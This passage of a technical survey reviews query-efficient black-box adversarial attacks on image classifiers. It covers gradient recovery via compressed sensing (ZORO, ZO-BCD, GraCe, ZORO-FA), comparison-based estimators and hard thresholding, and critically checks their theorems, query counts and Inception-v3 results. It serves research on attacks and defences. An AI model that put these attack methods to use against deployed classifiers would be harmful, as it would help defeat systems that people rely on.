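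The LASSO also shrinks large entries towards zero. Because this bias points the same way at every step, averaging over steps does not remove it. Wang and colleagues therefore correct the LASSO estimate by adding Aᵀ times the part of the readings that the estimate does not fit. This reduces the bias but adds noise to every entry, so the corrected estimate is no longer sparse and is less accurate for the gradient as a whole. The noise averages out over many steps. With T queries in all, their optimisation method gets within order T^(−1/4) of the minimum, or T^(−1/3) if the second derivatives also vary smoothly.

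They tested the method only on synthetic functions built to satisfy the sparsity assumption. In their conclusion, they note that few functions in practice are exactly sparse and leave weaker assumptions to future work.

### ZORO's error bound

In ZORO, Cai and colleagues weaken the assumption on the gradient g, requiring only that its i-th largest entry is at most i^(−q)·‖g‖₂ for some q above 1. All entries may be non-zero, and different entries may be large for different images.

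The algorithm draws its m sign vectors once and reuses them at every step. This is safe because, with high probability, a single random matrix works for all sparse vectors. At each step the algorithm measures the m slopes, runs CoSaMP to get an estimate ĝ with s non-zero entries, and moves x downhill by a fixed multiple of ĝ. Cai and colleagues chose CoSaMP over the LASSO because it was faster in their tests when d was large and s small, and because it avoids the LASSO's shrinkage. They also found that the LASSO needs a smaller θ as the gradient gets shorter, and the gradient's length isn't known in advance. In a synthetic test with 200 variables, the LASSO method stopped improving at an error of about 0.001.

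After n rounds of CoSaMP, the error satisfies

‖ĝ − g‖₂ ≤ (ψ + ρⁿ)‖g‖₂ + 2τσ/h + τhH/2

The term ψ accounts for the part of the gradient outside its s largest entries. It is zero if g is exactly s-sparse and otherwise falls in proportion to s^(1/2 − q). The term ρⁿ, with ρ below 1, approaches zero as CoSaMP runs longer. The last two terms are the noise and curvature errors from the slopes, multiplied by a constant τ of about 10.

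ZORO's main theorem for convex functions requires ψ to be at most 0.35. Substituting τ = 10 into the formula for ψ gives the sparsity needed to meet this bound. The last column assumes s ln(d/s) measurements with d = 150,528.

| Decay q | Least share of ‖g‖₂² in the largest entry | s needed for ψ ≤ 0.35 | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 15 | 138 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 94 | 694 |
| 1.2 | 62% | about 1,920 | about 8,400 |

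The second column follows from the definition of compressibility, which limits how much of the squared length the entries after the largest can hold together. The largest entry must hold the rest. Even as q approaches 1, its share is at least 35 per cent, so for an image, one pixel value or one frequency would account for over a third of the gradient's squared length. Allowing a constant C in front of i^(−q) removes this requirement but also multiplies ψ by C, so s has to increase.

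In ZORO's theorem for convex functions, the error in the gradient estimate, apart from noise and curvature, is less than 0.7 times the gradient's length. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is therefore above 0.71, compared with about 0.01 for NES. Such an estimate can save many steps if the gradient is compressible.

If the gradient is not sparse, keeping only s entries can make the estimate worse. Suppose the gradient is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, and the attacker measures the slope along 732 probes. Adding up the probes, each weighted by its slope, gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.07. Keeping only 100 entries lowers the cosine to less than 0.01 by a rough calculation, because noise largely determines which entries look biggest. Cai and colleagues say only that the estimate is still likely to point downhill.

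### The price of one gradient

ZORO sets m = b₁·s·ln(d/s), and Cai and colleagues say that a constant b₁ of about 1 is typically appropriate. For d = 150,528, one gradient takes about 730 queries at s = 100 and about 6,900 at s = 1,500. Both are far below the 150,529 queries the finite-difference method needs, but 6,900 is more than three times the 2,000 queries PPBA may use for an entire attack. Within 2,000 queries, ZORO could recover one gradient with s of about 325. If the attack needed ten gradients, it could use only about 200 queries for each, enough for s of about 22.

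These figures are optimistic, since l1 minimisation typically needs about 1,000 Gaussian measurements at s = 100. CoSaMP can work with fewer when the entries differ greatly in size, but the proof does not cover a constant of 1. The proof requires κ_4s ≤ 0.3843, so A may increase the squared length of a 4s-sparse vector by at most 38 per cent.

By random-matrix theory, for any fixed set of 4s columns, the largest factor by which A multiplies squared length is close to (1 + √(4s/m))². To keep this factor below 1.3843, as the theorem requires, m must be at least about 128s, which is 12,800 measurements at s = 100 and about 192,000 at s = 1,500. The second figure is more than the number of values in the image, so at that sparsity the theorem guarantees no saving over finite differences. Any saving in practice depends on CoSaMP working far outside the theorem's conditions.

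To avoid fixing s in advance, Cai and colleagues propose a variant called AdaZORO. It first measures s slopes and fits them using only the positions that were non-zero in the previous gradient. If the fit is poor, it measures more slopes and runs CoSaMP, then raises s by one at a time until the estimate fits the slopes well enough. In the worst case it uses about as many queries as finite differences. As printed, the algorithm's first check is weak because s unknowns can almost always fit s slopes exactly, even if the positions are wrong. Cai and colleagues used AdaZORO for a portfolio problem with 225 assets but not for their attack.

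### The noise floor

The noise term 2τσ/h grows as the probe size h shrinks, while the curvature term τhH/2 grows with h. Their sum is smallest at h = 2√(σ/H), where it equals

2τ√(σH)

More queries do not lower this floor, because the bound covers worst-case errors, which need not average to zero.

Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimals, so that σ = 0.005, and that τ = 10 and H = 1. The best h is then 0.14, and the bound allows an error of 1.4. For a gradient shorter than 1.4, that guarantee is no better than an estimate of all zeros, and many gradients are probably that short. In Guo's white-box test, perturbations of length about 2.0 were enough to change the label. The margin between two probabilities is at most 1, so its average slope along such a perturbation is at most 0.5.

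The margin loss also subtracts one rounded score from another, which doubles σ and raises the floor to 2.0. Ordinary rounding errors partly cancel, so the actual error should be smaller than the bound. The floor depends heavily on the precision of the returned scores. With six decimals, it would be 0.014 for a single score.

H = 1 is a favourable assumption, because H bounds a sum over about 23 billion second derivatives. If the loss had the same curvature c along every pixel value and no interaction between them, H would be 150,528c, and keeping it under 1 would require c to be below 0.000007. With H = 10,000, the floor is back at 1.4 even with six decimals. The image dimension can therefore still affect the bound through H, although the number of measurements depends on it only logarithmically.

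The best probe size in the two-decimal example is also impractical. A sign probe with h = 0.14 changes every pixel value by 0.14 and has an l2 length of about 55, eleven times the budget of 5 used for PPBA. Many values would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping them would change the measurement. The smallest sign probe that an ordinary image file can represent changes each value by one brightness step, h = 1/255, and at that size the noise term alone is about 25.

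### Which guarantees need exact sparsity

Cai and colleagues prove different results for different kinds of function. The table shows how the total number of queries grows with the desired accuracy ε when ε is above a limit set by the noise.

| Problem | Assumption on the gradient | Order of the query count |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | Compressible | s log(d)/ε |
| Convex loss with a convex regulariser | Exactly s-sparse | s log(d)/ε |
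| Non-convex loss | Exactly s-sparse | s log(d)/ε² |

For the convex problems, ε is the distance from the minimum value. The dependence on ε improves to log(1/ε) if the function also rises at least quadratically with distance from its minimisers. A regulariser, a known term added to the loss, can represent a constraint such as a norm budget or the limits on pixel values. Under these theorems, even a convex attack with a norm budget would therefore need an exactly sparse gradient.

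The loss of a deep classifier is not convex in the image, so only the last row could apply. In that row, ε bounds the length of the gradient when there is no regulariser. The theorem therefore guarantees a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be an adversarial image. Even this guarantee is weak when scores are rounded. With τ = 10, H = 1 and σ = 0.005, the constants in the proof require ε to be at least about 6.7, and the gradient at the original photograph may well be shorter than that.

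Random-direction methods such as NES do not generally exploit sparsity without a recovery algorithm. They in effect follow a smoothed version of the loss, whose gradient at any point mixes gradients from nearby points. If those gradients have their non-zero entries in different positions, the mixture has more than s non-zero entries. An earlier analysis by Balasubramanian and Ghadimi claimed roughly the opposite, but Cai and colleagues found an error in it. The earlier result holds only if the non-zero positions are the same at every point.

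### Probing along cosine waves

ZORO looks for sparsity among pixel values, but the same procedure works for frequencies. Let c = Ψg be the DCT coefficients of the gradient. If the attacker transforms a sign vector z into the image Ψᵀz and probes along it, the slope is

(Ψᵀz)ᵀg = zᵀΨg = zᵀc

apart from the usual errors. CoSaMP then returns an estimate of c, and multiplying it by Ψᵀ gives the gradient in pixels. Since Ψ preserves length, the error has the same length in both forms. The change of basis saves queries if the gradient has fewer large frequency coefficients than large pixel entries. The curvature bound H then applies to the second derivatives along the cosine waves, and their absolute values have a different sum.

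The attacker can also restrict the probes to a low-frequency block by setting the other entries of z to zero. This replaces d in the logarithm with k, the number of frequencies in the block. For PPBA's block of 1,500 frequencies and s = 100, s ln(k/s) is about 270, compared with 730 for the whole image, but the attacker loses the part of the gradient outside the block.

Without such a restriction, the attacker doesn't need to change the probes. Probing with random signs on the pixels gives the readings Ag = (AΨᵀ)c, and random sign matrices typically satisfy the RIP in any fixed orthogonal basis. The attacker can therefore use AΨᵀ as the sensing matrix and recover c from the same readings, or try several bases without further queries. Pixel-sign probes can also be stored in an image file without rounding error when h is a whole number of brightness steps, while cosine probes are distorted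 by rounding.

### ZORO against Inception-v3

Cai and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They worked directly on pixels, without the DCT, and sought a sparse perturbation by minimizing the attack loss plus a penalty on the number of changed pixels. This penalty is not convex, so none of the theorems above apply to the attack.

The full problem, which they describe as having 65,536 dimensions, was too large to handle at once. At each of 200 steps, they chose 2,000 pixels at random, probed them with 50 sign vectors and kept the 10 largest gradient entries. The rule for m gives a similar number of vectors, 10 · ln(200), or about 53. Each step takes about 51 queries, for a total of 10,200. The other methods used 10 queries per step for up to 1,000 steps. ZO-SCD estimates slopes one coordinate at a time, ZO-SGD averages random directions,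 and ZO-AdaMM adds momentum and adaptive step sizes.

The last column multiplies the average number of steps before the first success by the queries per step.

| Method | Success rate | Pixels changed | Reported l2 distortion | Steps to first success | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 0.89% | 57.5 | 240 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | 78% | 100% | 37.9 | 159 | 1,590 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 100% | 28.2 | 172 | 1,720 |
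| ZORO | 90% | 0.73% | 21.1 | 59 | about 3,000 |

ZORO succeeded most often and changed the fewest pixels. Cai and colleagues call its query count slightly worse than the others', but ZORO used 25 per cent more queries than ZO-SCD and nearly twice as many as ZO-SGD. With only 100 photographs, the 9-point gap between ZORO and ZO-AdaMM could be due to chance.

The distortion figures may be squared l2 norms. A perturbation that changes 0.89 per cent of Inception-v3's 268,203 input values, each by at most 1, has an l2 norm of at most 49, but ZO-SCD's figure is 57.5. If the figures are squared, ZORO's typical norm is about 4.6, close to the budget of 5 used for PPBA. Otherwise it is more than four times that budget. The ranking of the methods is the same either way.

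The small number of changed pixels is not evidence that the gradient is sparse. ZORO changes at most 10 pixels per step, so after 59 steps it has changed at most 590 of the 65,536 pixels, or 0.9 per cent. Any method that keeps only 10 entries at each step would produce a similarly sparse perturbation.

Isolated changes of this kind are easy to remove with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. When Cai and colleagues applied a filter of size 3, it restored the correct label for 92 per cent of the adversarial images but caused errors on 7 per cent of the corresponding originals. A filter of size 5 restored 69 per cent and caused errors on 29 per cent. The attack was not designed to get past the filter. A smooth low-frequency perturbation would probably survive it better, because neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts.

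### A direction from single bits

The same four researchers also studied what an attacker could recover from comparisons alone. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022), which first circulated in 2020, assumes that each comparison reveals only which of two points has the larger loss. For a small probe, the result is the sign of zᵀg. One-bit compressed sensing can recover the direction of a sparse gradient from such signs, but not its length, because a gradient ten times as long would give the same signs.

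Their method, SCOBO, draws m random vectors z_i of length 1 and records y_i = +1 if the loss rises along z_i and −1 if it falls. It then estimates the gradient's direction by solving

maximise Σ_i y_i z_iᵀv subject to ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

Without the l1 constraint, the solution is the sum of the y_i z_i, rescaled to length 1. HopSkipJump uses essentially this estimate at a decision boundary. The l1 constraint adds the assumption that the gradient is sparse. It moves every entry of the sum towards zero by the same amount, and sets entries smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero.

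SCOBO assumes that ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s·‖g‖₂. Every s-sparse vector satisfies this, and so do many vectors with no zeros. For example, s = 2.5 is enough if the sorted entries fall as 1/i². A vector of 150,528 independent Gaussian numbers would need an s of about 96,000.

Cai and colleagues show that if each comparison is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ, estimating the gradient's direction to within distance η takes on the order of s log(2d/s)/(η⁴γ²) comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons. ZORO is much more efficient when its readings are accurate, because if the gradient is exactly sparse, extra rounds of CoSaMP reduce the error without further queries.

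Since the length of the gradient is unknown, SCOBO either takes steps of a fixed length or uses further comparisons to choose the length. With fixed steps, it needs on the order of s·ε^(−3/2)·γ^(−2) comparisons in total, ignoring logarithms. The theorem assumes that the function is smooth and convex and rises at least quadratically away from its minimisers, and that γ stays the same however close the two losses are. Rounded scores violate the second assumption because small differences produce ties.

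The experiments did not include image classifiers. On synthetic functions with d = 500 variables and s = 20, SCOBO reached better accuracy than two earlier comparison-based methods. It used about 1,565 comparisons per gradient (20·s·ln(2d/s)), about three times the number of variables, so these tests do not show that it can work with fewer comparisons than variables. SCOBO also learned to control simulated robots with 16 to 102 parameters, although those problems were not convex and had no obvious sparse structure.

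Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, later adapted SCOBO to tune language models to human preferences. They proved a bound for smooth non-convex functions under the same l1 condition, so the gradient need not be exactly sparse. If the comparisons are error-free, on the order of s log(2d/s)/ε² of them, ignoring a smaller term, ensure that the gradient is shorter than ε at some point along the path, although comparisons alone cannot identify that point. For large models, they considered the constrained maximisation too computationally demanding and replaced it with a simpler clipping rule.

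### Why a comparison reveals more than a label

Suppose the correct class "dog" scores 0.70 on one image and 0.69 on a slightly altered copy, while the best rival stays at 0.20. An attacker who sees the scores can compare margin losses and tell that the change helped. An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot, because it is "dog" both times. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that extending standard attacks to this label-only setting means minimising a discontinuous step function, which gradient methods cannot do.

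Cheng and colleagues replaced the step function with a quantity that usually varies continuously, the distance from the photograph to the decision boundary in a given direction. A shorter distance means a smaller adversarial perturbation. Measuring the distance takes a binary search with many queries, but *Sign-OPT* (2019) introduced a single-query test for whether a small change of direction shortens it. If the boundary is 3 units away in the current direction, the attacker moves 3 units from the photograph in the new direction and checks the label. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in the new direction.

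Labels can therefore be used to compare distances, and SCOBO could in principle use these comparisons to search for a better direction. The sparsity assumption would then apply to the gradient of the distance with respect to direction instead of the gradient of the loss. Cai and colleagues mention the connection to label-only attacks but did not test SCOBO in one.

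## 2021 to 2026: structured matrices, wavelets and fewer measurements

ZORO, the gradient-recovery method of 2020, stores a large random matrix and needs more queries as the image dimension grows. Users also have to guess the gradient's sparsity, the probe size and the step size. Three later methods each address one of these problems. ZO-BCD uses less memory, GraCe needs fewer queries and ZORO-FA needs less tuning. Of the three, only ZO-BCD has published results on an image classifier. A separate line of work, hard thresholding, keeps the perturbation sparse instead of assuming that the gradient is sparse.

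### Random blocks

ZORO's matrix has one row per probe and one column per unknown. With 676,353 unknowns and 5 per cent of the gradient's entries non-zero, it needs about 101,000 rows, and storing its signs takes 8.6 gigabytes at one bit each. CoSaMP has to multiply by this matrix in every round. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, avoid such a large matrix by recovering only a small part of the gradient at a time. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ZORO.

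The ZO-BCD method shuffles the d unknowns and divides them into J equal blocks. At each step, it picks a block at random, probes it along m sign vectors that leave all other blocks unchanged, recovers that block's gradient with CoSaMP and takes a gradient descent step on that block. It reuses the same sign vectors for every block and every step. With about 4,000 blocks of 170 unknowns and 52 sign vectors, the matrix shrinks to 8,840 signs.

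The shuffling spreads the large gradient entries over the blocks. If each block were a patch of the image, a single patch might contain all s non-zero entries, and every block would need enough probes for that case. After shuffling, a block contains about s/J of them on average. Cai and colleagues prove that no block has more than 1.1·s/J non-zero entries with probability at least

1 − 2J·exp(−s/(300J))

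For s = 33,818, which is 5 per cent of 676,353, this bound is positive only up to about 28 blocks, but the image attack uses about 4,000. Each of those blocks contains 8.5 non-zero entries on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so roughly a quarter of them have more than the 10 entries that CoSaMP keeps.

The convergence theorem applies to convex functions with exactly sparse gradients, and its query count matches ZORO's up to logarithmic factors. ZORO's convex theorem requires only a compressible gradient, but Cai and colleagues leave open whether randomly chosen blocks of such a gradient are also compressible.

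Smaller blocks make each step faster but increase the number of steps. On a synthetic function with 20,000 variables, of which 200 mattered, ZO-BCD took 8 steps with 2 blocks, 45 steps with 8 blocks and 224 steps with 12. The total computing time, excluding the queries, was about 0.87, 0.24 and 0.58 seconds respectively. With 16 blocks, the method never reached the target accuracy.

### One random vector instead of a matrix

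A second version of ZO-BCD builds all its probes from a single random sign vector. Shifting the vector one place at a time, with the last entry moving round to the front, produces a circulant matrix. For the vector (1, 1, −1, 1), the rows are

(1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1)

The method keeps m of these rows, chosen at random, to form a partial circulant matrix. The computer needs to store only the original vector and the positions of the chosen rows. For a block of n unknowns, it can multiply by the matrix in O(n log n) time using the fast Fourier transform.

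Each row contains the same signs in a different order, so the rows are no longer independent. The known proof of the restricted isometry property for such matrices therefore requires more rows, on the order of s log²s · log²n instead of s log n, where s is now the sparsity within the block. For s = 10 and n = 170, s log n is about 51 and s log²s · log²n is about 1,400, although the block has only 170 values to measure.

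Cai and colleagues used 52 rows for both versions in the image attack anyway. Both had a success rate of 92 per cent, with an average of 2,131 queries for independent signs and 2,090 for the circulant matrix. The extra logarithmic factors made no practical difference on this problem. The proof for independent signs does not cover 52 rows either, since the random-matrix estimate of about 128s rows for ZORO gives about 1,280 at a sparsity of 10.

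### An attack on wavelet coefficients

ZORO had searched for a few pixels to change. Cai and colleagues instead changed a few wavelet coefficients, each of which is the amplitude of a short wave at one place and one scale. If W is the wavelet transform, the attack minimises

L(W⁻¹(Wx + v)) + β‖v‖₀

where ‖v‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries of v and β sets the penalty for each of them. The inverse transform spreads every change over a patch of pixels, so the result looks more natural than isolated altered pixels.

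Cai and colleagues expected the gradient to be sparser in wavelets than in pixels, because wavelets capture the important features of an image, but they did not report measuring this. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues had looked for sparsity in a wavelet basis on the same network and found no significant sparsity.

The test targeted Inception-v3 and used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label within 10,000 queries. The transform used long wavelets and padded the image at its borders, which raised the number of unknowns from 268,203 pixel values to 676,353 coefficients. One variant changed only the coefficients that were larger than 0.05 in the original photograph.

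| Method | Success rate | Reported l2 distortion | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 57.5 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | 78% | 37.9 | 1,590 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 28.2 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | 90% | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD, independent signs | 92% | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, circulant | 92% | 14.2 | 2,090 |
| ZO-BCD, large coefficients only | 96% | 13.7 | 1,662 |

The figures for the four older methods match those in the ZORO experiment, which attacked the pixels of 100 photographs, so Cai and colleagues probably carried them over. With 100 photographs, a success rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even the variant that reached 96 per cent is barely distinguishable from ZORO. The comparison also leaves out Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits. It doesn't include a run of ZO-BCD on pixels, so the lower distortion could come from the wavelets, the blocks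 or both.

Cai and colleagues call the distortion of 13.7 a record low, but it cannot be compared with results under an l2 budget of 5, such as PPBA's. Such a budget counts any perturbation longer than 5 as a failure, whereas Cai and colleagues set no limit and report the average. If 13.7 is an ordinary l2 norm, the average perturbation is nearly three times PPBA's limit. If it is a squared norm, as ZORO's figures may be, the typical length is about 3.7 and many of the attacks might pass. The distortion was also measured at the end of the attack, while queries were counted only until the first wrong label. A fair comparison would need the share of photographs with a perturbation shorter than 5 after a given number of queries, which the paper does not report.

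Each ZO-BCD step takes about 53 queries, so an average of 2,131 queries corresponds to about 40 steps. In 40 steps, the attack probes at most 1 per cent of its blocks and changes at most 400 coefficients. If a few coefficients carried nearly all of the gradient, a random 1 per cent of the blocks would usually miss them. The attack's success therefore suggests that many coefficients have useful slopes, which SimBA-DCT also relies on.

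Keeping more entries per block reduced the distortion. With 4,000 blocks, the distortion was 22.6 when 1 per cent of the gradient's entries were assumed to be non-zero, 16.5 at 2.5 per cent and 13.1 at 10 per cent. Varying the number of blocks between 2,000 and 12,000 made little difference.

Cai and colleagues also tested a simple defence that transforms the attacked image, sets small coefficients to zero and inverts the transform. The best setting used the DCT and restored the correct label for 79 per cent of the images on which the full wavelet attack had fooled the classifier. Filtering with the attack's own wavelets restored at most 74 per cent. They did not measure how many unattacked images the filter would spoil.

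A test on one-second speech recordings compared changing the sound wave directly with using wavelets. Untargeted ZO-BCD attacks succeeded almost every time with both methods. Changing the sound wave directly took 894 queries on average, but the noise was louder than the speech. With wavelets, the attack took 3,452 queries at the smaller of two step sizes, and the peak of the noise was about a fifth as high as the peak of the speech. The two methods used different step sizes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

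### Finding a large entry by a ratio

ZORO and ZO-BCD fix their probes in advance, whereas GraCe, the method Qiu and Tong introduced in *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (2024), chooses each probe using the results of earlier ones. GraCe extends the ratio trick, which locates a single non-zero entry from two readings, to gradients with more than one non-zero entry. It builds on an adaptive algorithm that Indyk, Price and Woodruff published in 2011 for linear measurements.

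GraCe randomly divides the d coordinates into groups of about d/s, so that many groups contain exactly one large gradient entry. It then searches each group in rounds.

1. Divide the group at random into D blocks, numbered from 1 to D, and give each coordinate i a random sign z_i.
2. Query the model at x + u, where u_i = h·z_i within the group and zero elsewhere.
3. Query it at x + v, where v_i is u_i multiplied by the number of i's block.
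4. Compute (L(x + v) − L(x)) / (L(x + u) − L(x)) and round the ratio to the nearest whole number. Keep the block with this number and discard the others.

Suppose a group of 12 coordinates is split into three blocks and has one large slope of 1.00, in block 2. With the random signs, the slopes add up to 0.03 in block 1, 0.98 in block 2 and 0.04 in block 3. The first difference, divided by h, is 0.03 + 0.98 + 0.04 = 1.05. The second is 0.03 + 2 · 0.98 + 3 · 0.04 = 2.11. The ratio is 2.01, so the search continues in block 2. In the next round, each of the block's four coordinates is its own block. If their signed slopes are 0.01, 0.02, 1.00 and −0.03, the ratio is 2.93, so the search picks the third coordinate. The two rounds take four queries, not counting the one at x. One more query measures the slope at the coordinate found.

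The number of blocks, D, has to start small because the small slopes are also multiplied by the block numbers, and large block numbers could shift the ratio to the wrong value. Each round discards most of the small slopes, so the next can use more blocks. Qiu and Tong recommend raising D to the power 3/2 after every round, which gives 20, 89 and 839 when starting from 20. GraCe then needs two rounds to reduce a group of 1,053 coordinates to 53 and then to 1, while halving the group each time would take about 11. Squaring the size of a group adds only one or two rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows as log log(d/s), and the query count for one gradient grows as s log log(d/s), compared with s log(d/s) for ZORO.

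Donoho's result that adaptive measurements help by at most a factor of two does not rule this out. That result applies to deterministic procedures on their worst-case vector, while GraCe randomises its groups and only has to succeed with high probability.

GraCe saves few queries at the size of an ordinary image. For d = 150,528 and s = 100, the settings from Qiu and Tong's synthetic tests give 143 groups. GraCe uses 572 queries to locate one entry in each group, 143 to measure those entries and one at x, for a total of 716. ZORO's rule gives about 730. If d were a thousand times larger, GraCe would need about 1,000 queries and ZORO about 1,420. A single pass of GraCe also misses many of the 100 large entries, because about half of them would share a group with another one. Repeating the search with new groups finds more of them but uses more queries.

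### What GraCe's guarantee needs

Qiu and Tong assume that at every point the s largest entries of the gradient account for at least a fixed share of its squared length. This is weaker than ZORO's condition because it does not specify how quickly the entries decrease. Their convergence theorem also covers non-convex functions, for which ZORO's theorem requires an exactly sparse gradient. As with ZORO, the point the theorem guarantees may not be an adversarial image.

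The search is guaranteed to find a large entry with probability at least 1/2 only if the entry exceeds the combined length of the rest of its group by a constant factor. This factor is about 579,000 in the 2011 algorithm. Qiu and Tong reduced it to about 135, mainly by using blocks of equal size, so that every round shrinks the group by a known amount.

A factor of 135 is still a strict requirement. Suppose 100 equal entries hold 90 per cent of a gradient's squared length and the other 150,428 hold the remaining 10 per cent. Each large entry then has 0.9 per cent, and the rest of its group may have at most 1/135² of that, which is less than the share of one average small entry. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any saving over finite differences for this gradient, although the search may well succeed in practice.

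GraCe also assumes that the model returns exact scores. If a service rounds a score to two decimals and the attacker uses that score as the loss, the first probe has to change the score by about 0.4 to guarantee that block 20 can be distinguished from its neighbours. In the second round, with 53 blocks, the change would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible because scores lie between 0 and 1. Qiu and Tong name noise as a limitation and suggest that error-correcting codes might help.

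They compared GraCe with 12 other methods, giving each the same number of queries. Two of the test problems were synthetic functions of 10,000 variables with sparse gradients near the path to the minimum. The third, which they call an attack, was to weaken the connection between two points of a real network by altering its links. This problem had 13,225 variables and did not involve a classifier. The table shows the lowest value each method reached as a fraction of the starting value.

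| Method | First synthetic function | Second synthetic function | Network links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.663 | 0.918 | 0.413 |
| LASSO | 0.474 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| ZORO | 0.513 | 0.025 | 1.000 |
| ZO-BCD | 0.007 | 0.028 | 1.000 |
| GraCe | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.324 |

GraCe did best on all three, but on the network problem its lead over the LASSO was small. ZORO and ZO-BCD made almost no progress there, and random search, which assumes no sparsity, did much better than both. The true sparsity of that problem is unknown, and Qiu and Tong used a value of 30. The result shows how badly CoSaMP-based methods can do on a function not designed to have a sparse gradient, although different settings might have helped them.

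### Automatic settings

An attacker using ZORO has to choose the sparsity, the probe size and the step size without knowing the gradient. Grapiglia and McKenzie, in *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients*, derive all three from a single counter j. Their method, ZORO-FA, starts every step with j = 0 and guesses a sparsity 2^j·s₀ and a curvature c = 2^j·c₀, where the curvature limits how fast the gradient can change. From these guesses it sets

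m = b·2^j·s₀·ln d, h = θε/(11·d·c) and a step size of 1/c

Here b is a constant, ε is the gradient length at which the method may stop, and θ controls how accurate the gradient estimate must be. ZORO-FA measures m slopes, runs CoSaMP to estimate the gradient (four rounds at θ = 0.25), and moves along the estimate. It accepts the move if the loss falls by at least ε²/(2c). Otherwise it raises j by one, which doubles both guesses, and measures again with a smaller probe.

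Once m reaches d, the method stops assuming the gradient is sparse and measures one value at a time. This fallback ensures progress for any loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate, but the failed attempts before it use many queries. For an image with 150,528 values, s₀ = 20 and b = 1, the first attempt uses 238 slopes. Ten failed attempts use about 244,000, and the full gradient brings the total to about 394,000 queries for one step, 2.6 times as many as using finite differences from the start.

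How soon an attempt succeeds depends on how fast the sorted gradient entries decrease. Grapiglia and McKenzie assume that the i-th largest is at most i^(−1/p) times the gradient's length, for some p between 0 and 1. The sparsity that guarantees a good enough estimate, which they call the effective sparsity, is

s(θ, p) = [(4/θ)·(13.2/√(2/p − 1) + 11/(1/p − 1))]^(2p/(2−p))

For θ = 0.25 and p = 0.5, the bracket is 16 · (7.6 + 11), or about 298, and the exponent is 2/3, which gives 45. For p = 0.9, the bracket is 16 · (11.9 + 99), or about 1,775, and the exponent is 1.64, which gives about 207,000.

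| p | Entries decrease as | Effective sparsity | Slopes for d = 150,528 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/i² | 45 | about 540 |
| 0.67 | 1/i^1.5 | about 500 | about 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 1/i^1.25 | about 8,400 | about 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1/i^1.11 | about 207,000 | about 2.5 million |

The formula does not depend on the image dimension. At p = 0.9, it requires more non-zero entries than the image has values, although the gradient still counts as compressible. Finite differences need fewer measurements once p exceeds about 0.81.

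These counts use b = 1, the value in the paper's ZORO-FA experiments. To guarantee the restricted isometry property with high probability, the theorem requires a b of about 2,340 at an effective sparsity of 45. The number of slopes would then be 1.26 million, eight times the number of values in the image. For an image of this size, meeting the theorem's requirement could save queries only if the effective sparsity were six or less.

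The prescribed probe size, h, is just as impractical. With θ = 0.25, ε = 0.01 and c = 1, h is about 1.5 billionths, while one brightness step in an image file is 1/255. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent a change that small to a bright pixel. The theory also assumes exact function values, so an attacker would have to use a much larger probe than this rule prescribes.

Grapiglia and McKenzie tested ZORO-FA on functions of up to 1,000 variables but not on classifiers. On two functions with sparse gradients, it beat ZORO even though ZORO received the correct sparsity of 30 and ZORO-FA started from 20. ZORO descended quickly at first and then stalled because it could not reduce its step or probe size. On a standard collection of 18 test problems, ZORO-FA again did well and ZORO did poorly. Only some of these functions had highly compressible gradients, so ZORO-FA's adaptive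 step size may have contributed as much as sparsity to its success there.

### Keeping the perturbation sparse

An attacker who wants to change only a few pixels can impose that limit directly. In *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding*, De Vazelhes, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the gradient from random directions, take a step, and then keep only the s largest entries of the perturbation and set the rest to zero, which is called hard thresholding. This method does not require the model's gradient to be sparse, as ZORO's theory does.

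The thresholding can undo the progress of a step. Suppose the best perturbation is (1, 0), the current one is (0.5, 0.6), and s is 1. Thresholding keeps the larger entry and returns (0, 0.6), which increases the distance to the best perturbation from 0.78 to 1.17. If the best perturbation has s* non-zero entries, thresholding can multiply the squared distance by up to

1 + 2√s*/√(s − s*)

For s = 5s*, this factor is 2, so a gradient step must more than halve the squared distance before thresholding to guarantee progress. Noisy gradient estimates make that difficult, so De Vazelhes and colleagues derived a minimum number of random directions per step.

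Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2024), in *New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, try to remove this minimum for attacks that use one perturbation on several images. Their methods store earlier gradient estimates for each image. At each step, one of them, SAGA-SZHT, picks an image i at random and uses

ĝ = ĝ_i(δ) − a_i + ā

where ĝ_i(δ) is the new estimate for that image, a_i is the stored one and ā is the average of all the stored estimates. The correction reduces the noise that comes from looking at one image at a time. Yuan and colleagues prove that the number of random directions then affects how fast the method converges but not whether it does. The proof requires the loss to behave like a convex function along sparse directions, which a deep classifier does not guarantee. For a single image, a_i equals ā, the correction vanishes, and SAGA-SZHT is the same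 as the 2022 method.

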